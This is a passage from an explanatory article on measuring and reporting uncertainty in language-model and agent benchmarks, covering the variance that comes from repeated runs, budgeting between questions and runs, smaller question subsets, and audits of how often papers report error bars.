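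In this simulation, the variance estimated from five run averages is typically off by about 70%, while the estimate from variation within each question is off by about 3%. The run averages are only five numbers, and they don't show which questions changed between runs because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

The factor of 500 applies when luck affects every question equally. In the 500-question example, most questions give the same result every time, so the factor for five complete runs would be about 60. That is still large enough to explain how six runs of SWE-agent could have almost identical scores even though the agent's results on individual tasks implied much more variation.

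The within-question method assumes that chance affects the score on each question independently. This is reasonable if the model generates each answer separately, but the method misses variance from outages, training seeds and anything else that shifts the score of a whole run. The estimate would also be too low if stored answers were reused. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, only Qwen-Turbo had a run-to-run variance close to zero, and it's impossible to tell from their data whether stored answers were the reason.

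Researchers with several complete runs can compare the two methods to look for shared shifts. In the example, the within-question variance predicts a standard deviation of 1.0 point between run averages. With five runs and independent luck, the observed standard deviation would exceed 1.5 points only about 5% of the time. A higher value would suggest that something affected whole runs. The 100-question pilot is much less sensitive because luck alone gives its run averages a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

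Estimating the question-sampling variance from repeated runs requires another correction. If the researchers average five attempts at each question, the variance of those averages still includes one fifth of the run-to-run variance. For the difference between two models in the example, they would get 0.032 + 0.10 / 5 = 0.052 instead of 0.032, which is 63% too high. Adding questions doesn't remove this bias. Wang found errors of about 70% on MATH500 without the correction, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

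Once the within-question variance is known, the fixed-benchmark interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 run-only standard errors. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with 99 problems and five runs, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true average for those problems 91–95% of the time. Resampling the five attempts at each problem without the R / (R − 1) correction reduced coverage to 86–91%.

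### Borrowing a variance

Researchers who can't afford a pilot can use a variance someone else has measured. Wang recommends that benchmark developers measure each kind of noise once and publish the results for later users. His own curves of noise against accuracy cover many benchmarks. Public question-level results from repeated runs are even better, because researchers can select the models and settings most like their own.

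Borrowing the run-to-run share of the total variance is safer than borrowing the run-to-run variance itself. A run-to-run variance of 0.05 measured at 70% accuracy is 24% of the total of 0.21. At 90% accuracy the total is only 0.09, so the same share gives a run-to-run variance of 0.021.

Even the run-to-run share of the variance differs greatly between models. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it ranges from 5% for Qwen-Turbo to 41% for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 26%. For a model with 70% accuracy on 500 questions, these extremes give run-only standard errors of 0.5 and 1.3 points. Under Wang's beta theory, the share is one half, which would give 1.4 points. Because the share varies this much, a borrowed estimate is better reported as a range than as a single value.

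Models with similar accuracy can have different run-to-run variances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 53.3% and 54.1% of the programming problems, but their variances were 0.042 and 0.087. The prompt may also affect variance. With a shorter prompt, the variance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.042 to 0.021 while its score changed by only 1.4 points, although part of the drop in variance could be chance because there were only 99 problems.

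A difference in temperature is a more predictable reason not to borrow a figure, since a higher temperature usually shifts variance from question sampling to luck. Wang also found that distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, tend to have success rates on individual questions that are further from 0% and 100% than those of other models with the same accuracy, so a figure borrowed from an ordinary model would probably be too low. For agents, the harness and step limits should match as well, because they affect how often an early mistake ruins an attempt.

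### Next-token probabilities

For some tests, researchers can eliminate run-to-run variance instead of estimating it. Before a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), it calculates a probability for every possible token. If a multiple-choice prompt makes the model answer immediately with one letter, the probability of the correct letter is the model's expected score on that question. Miller recommends recording this probability instead of sampling one letter and scoring it 0 or 1.

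If the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.8, the question scores 0.8, whereas a sampled answer would score 1 in 80% of attempts and 0 in the rest. Scoring with probabilities gives the same precision from one run as averaging unlimited sampled runs, which in the 500-question example would halve the standard error of a paired difference. The probabilities are also the success rates on each question, so we can use them to calculate the run-to-run variance that ordinary sampling would have produced.

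The average probability that a model gives the correct letter is its expected accuracy when it samples its answers. This can differ from the share of questions on which the correct letter is the most probable one, so a paper has to state which it reports. The probabilities must also be computed at the temperature the paper means to evaluate.

This method doesn't work for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning text, which would be different on another attempt. An agent's result depends on many such texts. Some providers also don't disclose token probabilities. The method therefore suits short multiple-choice tests much better than the expensive evaluations that researchers can afford to run only once.

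It could also reduce the randomness of a judge model that gives its verdict in one token. However, a judge that skips its reasoning can reach different verdicts, as in Yorke's experiment, so the researchers would be measuring a different judgement more precisely.

### Pooling the models

The pilot made repeated attempts with only three of the 20 models, but a hierarchical Bayesian analysis can estimate the run-to-run variance of all 20 together. It assumes that the models' variances are spread around a common average, and estimates both the average and the spread from the data. The fewer repeats a model has, the more the analysis pulls its estimate towards the average.

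This favours a pilot that covers all 20 models. For the same $2,400, the researchers could repeat 60 randomly chosen questions once on each model. Each model's variance estimate would have a standard error of about 0.019. Among the 14 models that Zhou and colleagues analysed, the run-to-run variance averaged 0.049, and its true value seems to vary between models with a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the 20 models vary by as much, combining each model's estimate with the average across models reduces its error to about 0.012. That is almost as good as the 0.010 from the three-model pilot, and it applies to every model in the table.

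*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and free software for such analyses, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. The analyst specifies how a success probability depends on factors such as the model, the task and its difficulty, and chooses priors, which describe how plausible the analyst considers different values before seeing the data. The software then draws thousands of plausible sets of values in four separate chains. If the chains disagree, the results are unreliable, and the analyst has to revise the specification or draw more samples.

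Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the framework on three cases, two of which used only the first attempt at each question. In one of those two, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions with an estimated accuracy of 47% and 6,768 reasoning questions with an estimated accuracy of 84%. Pooling all answers would give an overall accuracy of about 78%, because most of the questions tested reasoning. The hierarchical analysis gave an overall estimate of about 65%, the same as a simple average of the two accuracies, so this case mainly illustrates how to weight subjects.

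The other case is closer to the problem of run-to-run variance. Four models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, with about ten repeats per task. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted the 11,650 results better than a plain binomial model. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek also found that a beta-binomial model fitted better on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use tools.

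A better fit doesn't prove that the intervals have the stated coverage. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared hierarchical models with simple intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agentic benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resampled whole groups. This stability is useful, but a strong prior can also produce it by keeping the estimate near the same value regardless of the data.

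In the coding and reasoning case, the prior assumed that accuracy differed little between subjects, with a typical spread of about 0.1 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of success). The observed difference was about 1.8. Thousands of answers outweighed the prior, but with only 20 questions per subject, the prior would have pulled the two estimates almost together. Researchers with few repeats should try several reasonable priors and report whether the conclusions change.

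Researchers with a small budget should also avoid the rule in Luettgau and colleagues' framework that treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. With little data, an interval can be so wide that it contains almost any other, so researchers could declare two models equivalent when they don't know whether the models differ.

Pooling single attempts is not enough to estimate run-to-run variance. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, using 29,923 attempts from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Repeats of the same task, model and harness were rare, so they could not separate luck from how well a particular model and harness suit a particular task. They combined the two in one term, whose size comes from the mathematical form of their statistical model.

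Pooling can still help with other dependencies in single-run data. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray use pooling when data are limited and similar prompts produce related results. Their model groups prompts with similar meanings, and they tested it on benchmarks that measure resistance to adversarial attacks.

### How many runs are worth buying

Once the researchers have estimates of both variances, they can calculate how to divide a budget between questions and runs. Let V_Q be the question-sampling variance and V_R the run-to-run variance. Preparing a question costs c_Q, and each attempt at it costs c_A. With N questions and R runs, the budget is:

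B = N × (c_Q + R × c_A)

Substituting N = B / (c_Q + R × c_A) into the earlier formula for the variance of a score gives:

variance = (V_Q + V_R / R) × (c_Q + R × c_A) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives two terms that don't depend on R, one that grows with R (R × V_Q × c_A) and one that shrinks (V_R × c_Q / R). Their sum is smallest when the last two are equal, which gives the optimal number of runs:

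R* = √(V_R × c_Q / (V_Q × c_A))

Zhou and colleagues derived this formula for a single model. If questions cost nothing to prepare, R* is zero, which in practice means doing one run on as many questions as possible. On their benchmark, five runs would be optimal if a new question cost about 73 to 88 times as much as one attempt, depending on how they averaged the variances.

When 20 models share the same questions, c_A is the cost of one attempt by all 20, which is $40 in the example. Suppose a new question costs $100 to write and check. For a single model's score, R* is √(0.05 × 100 / (0.16 × 40)) = 0.9, so one run is best. For the difference between two close competitors, variances of 0.10 and 0.032 replace 0.05 and 0.16, and R* rises to 2.8, so three runs on fewer questions would separate the models best.

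The exact number of runs matters little near the optimum. With $100 questions, two runs would give a standard error for the paired difference only about 1% larger than three runs would. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly small effect. If five runs were optimal under the assumed prices but problems cost ten times as much, the interval would be only 1.3% wider than the best achievable. If they cost a tenth as much, it would be 9% wider. A rough pilot is therefore good enough for choosing the number of runs, even though it estimates the ceiling poorly.

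### Ways to spend a second $20,000

The researchers have already run each model once and now receive another $20,000. The table excludes the cost of writing new questions, which are assumed to resemble the old ones.

| Use of the money | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| A second run of all 20 models | 1.9 | 1.3 |
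| 500 new questions, one run each | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| A $2,400 pilot and 440 new questions | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Four more runs of the five leading models | 1.8 for those five | 1.0 between those five |

All values are in points under the question-population reading. If questions are free, a pilot plus 440 new questions is attractive because it is almost as precise as 500 new questions and also provides an estimate of the run-to-run variance.

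The cost of writing questions can reverse this order. For paired differences, a second run is a better purchase when a new question costs more than about $26. For single scores, the threshold is about $256. Having a specialist write an agent task and a colleague check it could easily cost more than $26, so a second run may be the cheaper way to distinguish closely matched models.

Repeating only the five leading models gives the most precise comparison where readers care most, but the original run probably overstates their scores because it helped to select them. Using only the four new runs removes the bias from lucky answers but increases the standard error of a paired difference from 1.0 to 1.1 points. Any advantage the leaders gained because the benchmark's questions happened to suit them remains.

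The researchers could also choose the number of attempts as they go. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends adding attempts until each model's Bayesian interval reaches a width chosen in advance, and allows evaluators to include earlier evidence when they can justify it. Models with consistent results then need fewer attempts. The chosen width has to be achievable, however. If the 500 questions are treated as a sample from a larger population, no number of repeats on them would narrow the interval around a 70% score below ±3.5 points.

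Researchers who want to rank models independently of their software harness should consider adding a second harness before a second run. Hardy and colleagues estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means that lasting differences explain all the variation in the measured scores. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves, averaged over possible harnesses. Even infinitely many similar tasks would raise reliability for the models themselves by at most 0.10.

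For a claim about agent tasks in general, adding benchmarks can help more than enlarging one. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The projection comes from a statistical model and assumes that the benchmarks are similarly informative.

### When the evaluation includes training

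Researchers studying a new training method have to repeat the training to measure how much its results vary. The within-question method misses the effect of the training seed, so they have to use the spread of average scores between separately trained models.

Run-to-run spread is hard to measure with only a few trainings. If the scores from five trainings have a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 points. On The Well, a collection of physics simulations where one evaluation costs about $2,400, five trainings of a single model design would cost about $12,000.

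The ideal way to estimate run-to-run variance is to repeat the whole training process each time, including the search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Since this search requires many trainings, researchers often do it once and then vary only the starting weights. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) found that varying more factors at once, such as the data split and the order of the data, came closer to the ideal result than varying only the starting weights, and took 51 times less computation than the ideal experiment.

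Using a different data split for each training scatters the individual scores more but makes their average more precise, because the average no longer depends on one arbitrary split. Suppose the choice of split contributes a variance of 4 and the starting weights contribute 1, both in squared points. If five trainings use the same split but different starting weights, averaging reduces only the variance from the starting weights, and the variance of the average is 4 + 1/5 = 4.2. If each training also has its own split, the variance of the average is (4 + 1) / 5 = 1.

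The 51-fold figure compares the compute this method needs with what the ideal experiment needs. The method still requires several trainings, so a group that now trains once would need more compute to get error bars. The study also concerned conventional machine learning tasks that were small enough to train repeatedly. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend judging a new method by how likely it is to beat the old one in a single run, as well as by the average difference.

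In later work on language models, the effect of the training seed depended on the benchmark. Wang used paired tests to compare models that differed only in their seeds. If the seed had no effect beyond chance variation on each question, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More pairs than that differed on the question-answering benchmark NQ, and fewer did on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. On a benchmark like NQ, a significant difference between two models trained once each could therefore come from the seeds rather than the training methods.

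Averaging successive checkpoints reduces the random variation between them but not the effect of the seed, which all the checkpoints share. A smooth training curve doesn't measure question-sampling variance, because every point on it is measured on the same questions.

Varying several factors at once can also improve evaluations that involve no training. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) warns that, for agents that operate computer applications, resampling only the repeated attempts greatly understates the uncertainty. It proposes a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples the scenarios within each application, then the environment configurations, and then the attempts. If the researchers in the example were testing such agents, they could change the configuration with each repeat in their pilot to cover a source of variation that identical reruns miss, at little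 extra cost.

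## Using fewer questions to afford more runs

Evaluators who can't afford to repeat a whole benchmark could repeat a subset of its questions instead. For a 500-question benchmark, running 100 questions five times costs the same as running all 500 once. Whether this is a good trade depends on how the evaluators choose the questions and on whether they want to estimate a score or rank models.

### What a random subset costs

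The simplest way to shorten a benchmark is to draw questions at random. The average over the subset is an unbiased estimate of the full score, but the standard error with 100 questions is about 2.2 (√5) times that with 500. Repeating the 100 questions recovers little of the lost precision. Since the questions already exist, the best use of a fixed number of attempts is one run on as many questions as possible, both for a single score and for a paired difference.

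| Design | Cost per model | Standard error of one score | Standard error of a paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 questions, one run | $1,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 250 random questions, two runs | $1,000 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 random questions, five runs | $1,000 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 random questions, one run | $200 | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The standard errors are in points and use the question-population reading. The loss is even greater under the fixed-benchmark reading, because skipping questions adds a sampling error that the full benchmark doesn't have. The standard error of one score then rises from 1.0 point for the full run to 3.7 points for 100 questions run five times each.

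### Choosing representative questions

More elaborate methods use the question-level results of models that have already been run on the full benchmark, called source models. If every source model gets two questions either both right or both wrong, one of the questions can stand in for the other. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar patterns of success. The evaluator then runs the new model on only the most central question in each group and weights each answer by the size of its group.

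Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead describes each question and each model with a few numbers. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + exp(−α × θ + β))

Here θ is the model's ability, a higher β makes the question harder, and α determines how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with α = 1 and β = 1, models with abilities of 0.5 and 1.5 succeed 38% and 62% of the time. On a question with α = 3 and β = 3, they succeed 18% and 82% of the time, so an evaluator learns more from the second question about which model is stronger. When a benchmark tests several skills, α and θ each become a list of numbers, one per skill.

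The evaluator first estimates α and β for every question from the source models' results. The new model then answers a subset of the questions, and the evaluator finds the θ that best fits its answers. The formula gives the model's probability of success on each skipped question, and these probabilities replace the missing results in the average.

According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, Perlitz and colleagues (2023) found that HELM, a large collection of language model tests, gave nearly the same ranking with 100 to 200 times less computation. Vivek and colleagues (2023), who introduced the clustering method as "anchor points", ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt using 1 to 30 examples. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) combined clustering with item response theory to estimate scores on MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions from 100 of them,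 with an average error of about 2 points.

Most of that 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a less precise score. For a model with 70% accuracy, about 330 random questions would also give an average error of 2 points. Careful selection and prediction therefore cut the number of questions to about a third of what a random sample would need for the same precision.

### Why a random sample with a regression did so well

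In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. They used a random three quarters of the models as source models and estimated the scores of the rest from 50 questions each.

The average score on 50 random questions differed from the full score by a mean of 4.8 points. The best method based on item response theory reduced this error to 3.3 points. A much simpler method reduced it to 2.9 points. It draws the questions at random and predicts the full score from the 50 results using ridge regression, which fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best one lowered the error only to 2.7 points.

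A random subset may happen to be harder than the whole benchmark, which makes the plain average too low. The regression corrects for this using the source models' results, which show how much harder the subset is. It also gives more weight to questions whose results track the full score closely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning how subset results relate to the full score matters much more than selecting the questions.

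They also write that no method beat random sampling with twice as many questions, but their average results don't support this. The plain average was off by 3.3 points with 100 questions, more than the regression was with 50.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that selection mattered more. They chose questions whose results predicted the total score but overlapped little with each other, and used a regression that also considers pairs of questions. On benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring, this combination beat the other methods with results from 30 or 50 source models, but did poorly with very few.

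### When the new model is better than the old ones

Zhang and colleagues then used the weaker half of the models as source models and the top 30% as the new ones. With 50 questions, the regression's average error rose to 13.6 points, compared with 4.6 for the plain random average. With 200 questions, the plain average's error fell to 2.0 points, but the regression's was still 11.1.

A question that every source model failed gives a regression no information, so it gets no weight, and the prediction doesn't change if a new model solves it. Ridge regression also pulls predictions towards the middle of the scores it was fitted on. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao saw this in their predictions, which were too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. They advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models.

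One method still beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Augmented inverse propensity weighting uses predictions only to correct a random sample. With n of the N questions sampled, the estimate is:

sample average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for skipped questions − average prediction for sampled questions)

Suppose an evaluator samples 100 of 500 questions and the model solves 66% of them. The source models' results predict a score of 68% on the sampled questions and 72% on the skipped ones. The sampled questions therefore appear to be 4 points harder than the skipped ones, which make up 80% of the total, so the estimate is 66 + 0.8 × 4 = 69.2%. Poor predictions make the correction less useful, but the estimate still approaches the true score as the sample grows. For the stronger models, the method reduced the error by only 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200.

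Benchmark papers usually test the newest models, for which predictions based on older models are least reliable. When a paper introduces a new benchmark, there are no source models to predict from until someone has run some models on every question.

### Luck in the data used for selection

Source models have usually attempted each question only once, so their results are partly luck. Suppose two questions require exactly the same skill, and half of the variation between models' results on each question is luck. The correlation between the two sets of results would be 0.5 instead of 1, and a clustering algorithm might put the questions in different groups. The problem is worse when the source models are similar, because luck then usually causes most of their disagreements, as Wang found.

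Luck also distorts estimates of task difficulty. If 20 agents each have a 25% chance of solving a task and try it once, there is a 38% chance that at least six succeed, for an observed pass rate of 30% or more. With five attempts per agent, the chance of a rate that high falls to about 15%.

Luck in the new model's answers also affects the score more when there are fewer questions. If one question stands for a group that makes up 20% of the benchmark, a single lucky answer raises the estimated score by 20 points. Repeating that question reduces the effect of luck, but doesn't show whether the new model would do equally well on the rest of the group.

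### Preserving a ranking or estimating a score

A subset of questions can overstate every model's score by 5 points and still rank the models correctly. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, therefore tested rankings directly. They looked for the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which a subset ranked two models in the same order as the full benchmark at least 80% of the time.

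With 10 questions from MMLU, this difference was 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for the *tinyBenchmarks* method. With 500 questions, it was 2 points for both. On the larger benchmarks, random sampling became competitive with the selection methods at about 250 questions. Small subsets did worst at ordering models of similar size. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were at most 5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which was too close for a 25-question subset to order reliably. A high correlation between two complete rankings can hide such failures, because pairs of very different models are easy to order.

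Choosing questions by difficulty can preserve the ranking of models while making their scores badly wrong. Suppose that, in the 500-question example, all models always solve the same 250 questions, never solve another 50, and differ only on the other 200. A model with 70% accuracy on the full benchmark solves half of those 200. Running only the 200 gives a score of 50% with a usual 95% interval of 43% to 57%, which excludes the true 70%. The interval reflects only random variation, not the bias from choosing the questions, and repeated runs would only narrow it around the wrong value.

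### Agent tasks of middling difficulty

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks where 30% to 70% of earlier attempts succeeded. In item response theory, a result is most informative about ability when the chance of success is 50%. Tasks that almost every agent solves or fails provide little information about which agent is better.

Ndzomga tested the filter on eight agent benchmarks. He used some agents' results to choose the tasks, then checked the ranking of the agents he had left out. He did this in five ways, leaving out one agent at a time, one agent among those with the same harness, a random fifth of the agents, all agents with one harness, or agents that appeared later.

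The filter failed on SciCode, where only four of the 65 tasks were suitable. On the other seven benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, reducing their number by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. This is slightly less than the factor of 2 to 3.5 that *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports. Across these seven benchmarks, the filtered tasks ranked agents with an average correlation of 0.94 to the full benchmark's ranking (1 means an identical order), compared with 0.88 for random subsets of the same size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had the most agents and five attempts per task, both averaged 0.98. Random subsets also varied more, and an unlucky one could do much worse than average.

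Scores were harder to predict than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores when Ndzomga left out one agent at a time, but only 54% when he left out a random fifth of the agents. He therefore recommends reporting only rankings from the reduced set and occasionally running the full benchmark to check that the chosen tasks still work.

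A high rank correlation may not be enough for someone choosing between two particular agents. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) replayed public results to find the smallest share of tasks that reproduced the full benchmark's decision about which of two agents scored higher. The subset had to represent every group of tasks, such as every software repository, with at most 5% errors in each direction and at most 25% of comparisons undecided. AppWorld, a benchmark of agents that operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and the customer service benchmark tau-bench needed 25%. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough because too many comparisons remained undecided. Lite needed fewer tasks when Huang tested only whether one agent led by more than 5 or 10 points.

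### Stopping early with a valid interval

An evaluator could also ask questions in random order and stop once the result is precise enough. But the usual 95% interval assumes that the number of questions doesn't depend on the results. If an evaluator compares two equally good models, checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one appears, they will report a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

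*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true score. The evaluator can therefore check the interval after every question and stop at any time. Each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval for the same number of questions, so the method saves money only if the evaluator can stop early enough.

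Other methods use the results so far to choose the next question. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) uses a statistical model of earlier results to pick informative questions under a fixed budget. With enough questions, its intervals have the stated coverage even if the statistical model is wrong. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that intervals from earlier adaptive methods may fail if an evaluator keeps checking them and stops when the result looks good. It offers a method whose intervals remain valid when evaluators do this.

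### Keeping every question and repeating some

In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) directly tested the tradeoff between using more questions and repeating each question more often. They used recorded attempts from 16 model configurations, each of which had tried 880 LiveCodeBench programming tasks five times. They tried to estimate each configuration's average over all 4,400 attempts from only 1,100 of them.

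Their design used one random attempt at every task and a second attempt at 220 randomly chosen tasks. If the two attempts at a task rarely disagree, the unseen attempts probably wouldn't change the score much, so the interval can be narrower. Compared with drawing 1,100 of the 4,400 attempts at random, the design gave narrower intervals for 15 of the 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 31%.

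At the four budgets where Cheng and colleagues skipped some tasks to repeat others, the intervals were wider than those from random sampling for all 16 configurations, typically by about 30%. Repeats also rarely helped in their agent data, where the design that covered every task gave narrower intervals in only 6 of 144 conditions. All these intervals use the fixed-benchmark reading.

### When to trade questions for repeats

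Trading questions for runs works best for ranking models when the evaluator can drop questions on which the models don't differ. In the example with 200 informative questions, those 200 include all 66 disagreements between two close models. One run on them gives the same result in McNemar's test as a run on all 500, at 40% of the price. Two runs on the 200 cost $800 per model, which is less than one full run, and reduce the standard error of the difference, measured on the full benchmark's scale, from the full run's 1.6 points to 1.3.

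But the researchers must first identify the informative questions. Ndzomga estimates that this takes 5 to 10 full runs for a first selection and about 15 for a stable one. If the researchers ran 15 of their 20 models in full and the other five once on the 200 questions, they would save only $3,000 of the $20,000. The filter is more useful to people who later add many models to an established benchmark. They should also run a random sample of the dropped questions, because a much better model may solve some that all earlier models failed.

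Repeats are also necessary when the claim is about consistency. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a result on tau-bench in which success fell from 60% in a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight. Adding more questions with one attempt each could not have revealed this drop. Eight attempts at each of 100 randomly chosen tasks would measure the 25% with a standard error of 4.3 points, which is precise enough to detect it.

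## What published benchmarks and model reports show

Most benchmark papers don't report a standard error, although computing one after a run takes one line of code and no further model calls. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

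### How often papers report any uncertainty

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini removed the clearly off-topic articles, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445.

The 445 papers are most of the eligible papers at those conferences, so mistakes in reading them matter more than sampling error. If they were a random sample, the 16.0% would have a 95% interval of about ±3.4 points. One reviewer coded each paper, and a second simplified the answers into categories. When two reviewers independently coded 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean agreeing on about 76% of papers. But the average covers 30 questions,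 and agreement on the statistics question may have been higher or lower.

The 16.0% includes papers that measured only part of the uncertainty. Bean and colleagues praise GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for comparing models over several runs with standard deviations, but those standard deviations don't cover the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Papers that treat their questions as a random sample often don't have one, since only 7.0% of the benchmarks chose all their questions at random. The review stops in 2024, the year Miller's guide to error bars appeared, so we can't tell from it whether practice has improved since.

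An older and much smaller audit, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), found a higher share. It scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria, and at least two reviewers agreed on the result for each benchmark. The developers of 14 benchmarks had neither evaluated a model more than once nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty. The other 10 (42%) had done at least one of these, but *BetterBench* favoured widely used benchmarks and counted repeated evaluation as enough, so the two audits don't show that the share has fallen.

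Evaluations of possible harm also often omit error bars. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that test hiring software for bias. In 75% of cases, the studies reported results without any estimate of variability.

### Agent benchmarks and the argument from cost

Bjarnason and colleagues write that most papers on agents report a score from one run per task, but give no count. *FlyAOC* (2026), a benchmark of agents that curate a database of fruit fly genes, says that five influential agent benchmarks (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) reported scores without confidence intervals or significance tests. It attributes the omission to the cost of running long agent tasks.

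Cost explains the lack of repeated runs in these papers but not the lack of error bars, which can be computed from a single run. *FlyAOC* computes intervals by resampling the genes in its existing results, which takes almost no compute, and warns that these intervals do not measure variation between runs. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which builds harder tasks for agents, cites the cost of model calls as its reason for not running additional seeds. It reports no error bars, although it could have computed some from its results for each task.

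*ClawForge* (2026), a benchmark for command-line agents, gives a different reason. It says that it is a study of how to build a benchmark, not a contest between nearly tied models, and advises readers to give more weight to large, stable gaps than to tiny differences between neighbours in the ranking. The advice is sensible, but readers need an error bar to know which gaps are large. The paper also describes its outcomes as deterministic on a fixed set of tasks. Fixing the tasks makes the scoring repeatable, but an agent can still act differently on a second attempt.

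Some agent papers publish two averages from which readers can calculate the missing run-to-run variance. Tau-bench introduced pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If x is the agent's success probability on a task, pass^1 is the average of x and pass^2 is the average of x². Their difference is the average of x(1 − x), which is the run-to-run variance per task. An agent with a pass^1 of 60% and a pass^2 of 50% on 50 tasks therefore has a run-to-run variance of 0.10, and a single run has a standard error from run-to-run variation alone of √(0.10 / 50), or 4.5 points.

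*FlyAOC* also mentions BrowserGym, a large evaluation of web agents that reports uncertainty for its success rates and documents what it left out for lack of money. Such openness is unusual. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored eight agent papers and four papers on older, static benchmarks from 0 to 1 for how fully they described their evaluations. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. None of the agent papers disclosed the cost of its model calls, so readers can't judge whether repeated runs would have been affordable. The audit's five categories don't include error bars.

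### What the published error bars measure

Readers can misinterpret a chart if they assume the wrong kind of error bar. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, collected recent examples in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. He chose reports he had come across, so they illustrate current habits but don't show how common each one is.

| Report or leaderboard | What it shows | Described by |
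|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 report (2024) | 95% intervals for single scores, from the formula for right-or-wrong answers | Miller, Wang |
| Terminal-Bench paper (2026) | Variation between runs | Wang |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | One run per combination of model and benchmark | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Anthropic's recent benchmark charts | Bars from resampling "within problems", with no stated confidence level | Arawjo |
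| Google DeepMind's multi-agent mathematics system | Accuracy ± one standard error | Arawjo |
| Scale AI | Average ± an unlabelled range | Arawjo |
| Epoch AI | Standard errors, labelled in only two views of the data | Arawjo |
| METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete | 95% intervals | Arawjo |

The Llama 3 report was unusual in 2024 for printing confidence intervals on many benchmarks. It applied a formula meant for right-or-wrong scoring to benchmarks that give partial credit, which tended to make the intervals too wide. Miller points out that the report also treated related questions as independent, which probably made the intervals on reading tests too narrow.

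The Llama 3 intervals also make it hard to compare models. On HumanEval, they are about ±7 points. Wang notes that two scores with independent errors would have to differ by about 10 points for the difference to be significant, and that many of the report's comparisons fall below this threshold. His rule of thumb for models that answer the same questions lowers it to about 7 points. A reader who has only the printed intervals could therefore dismiss a significant gap of 8 or 9 points.

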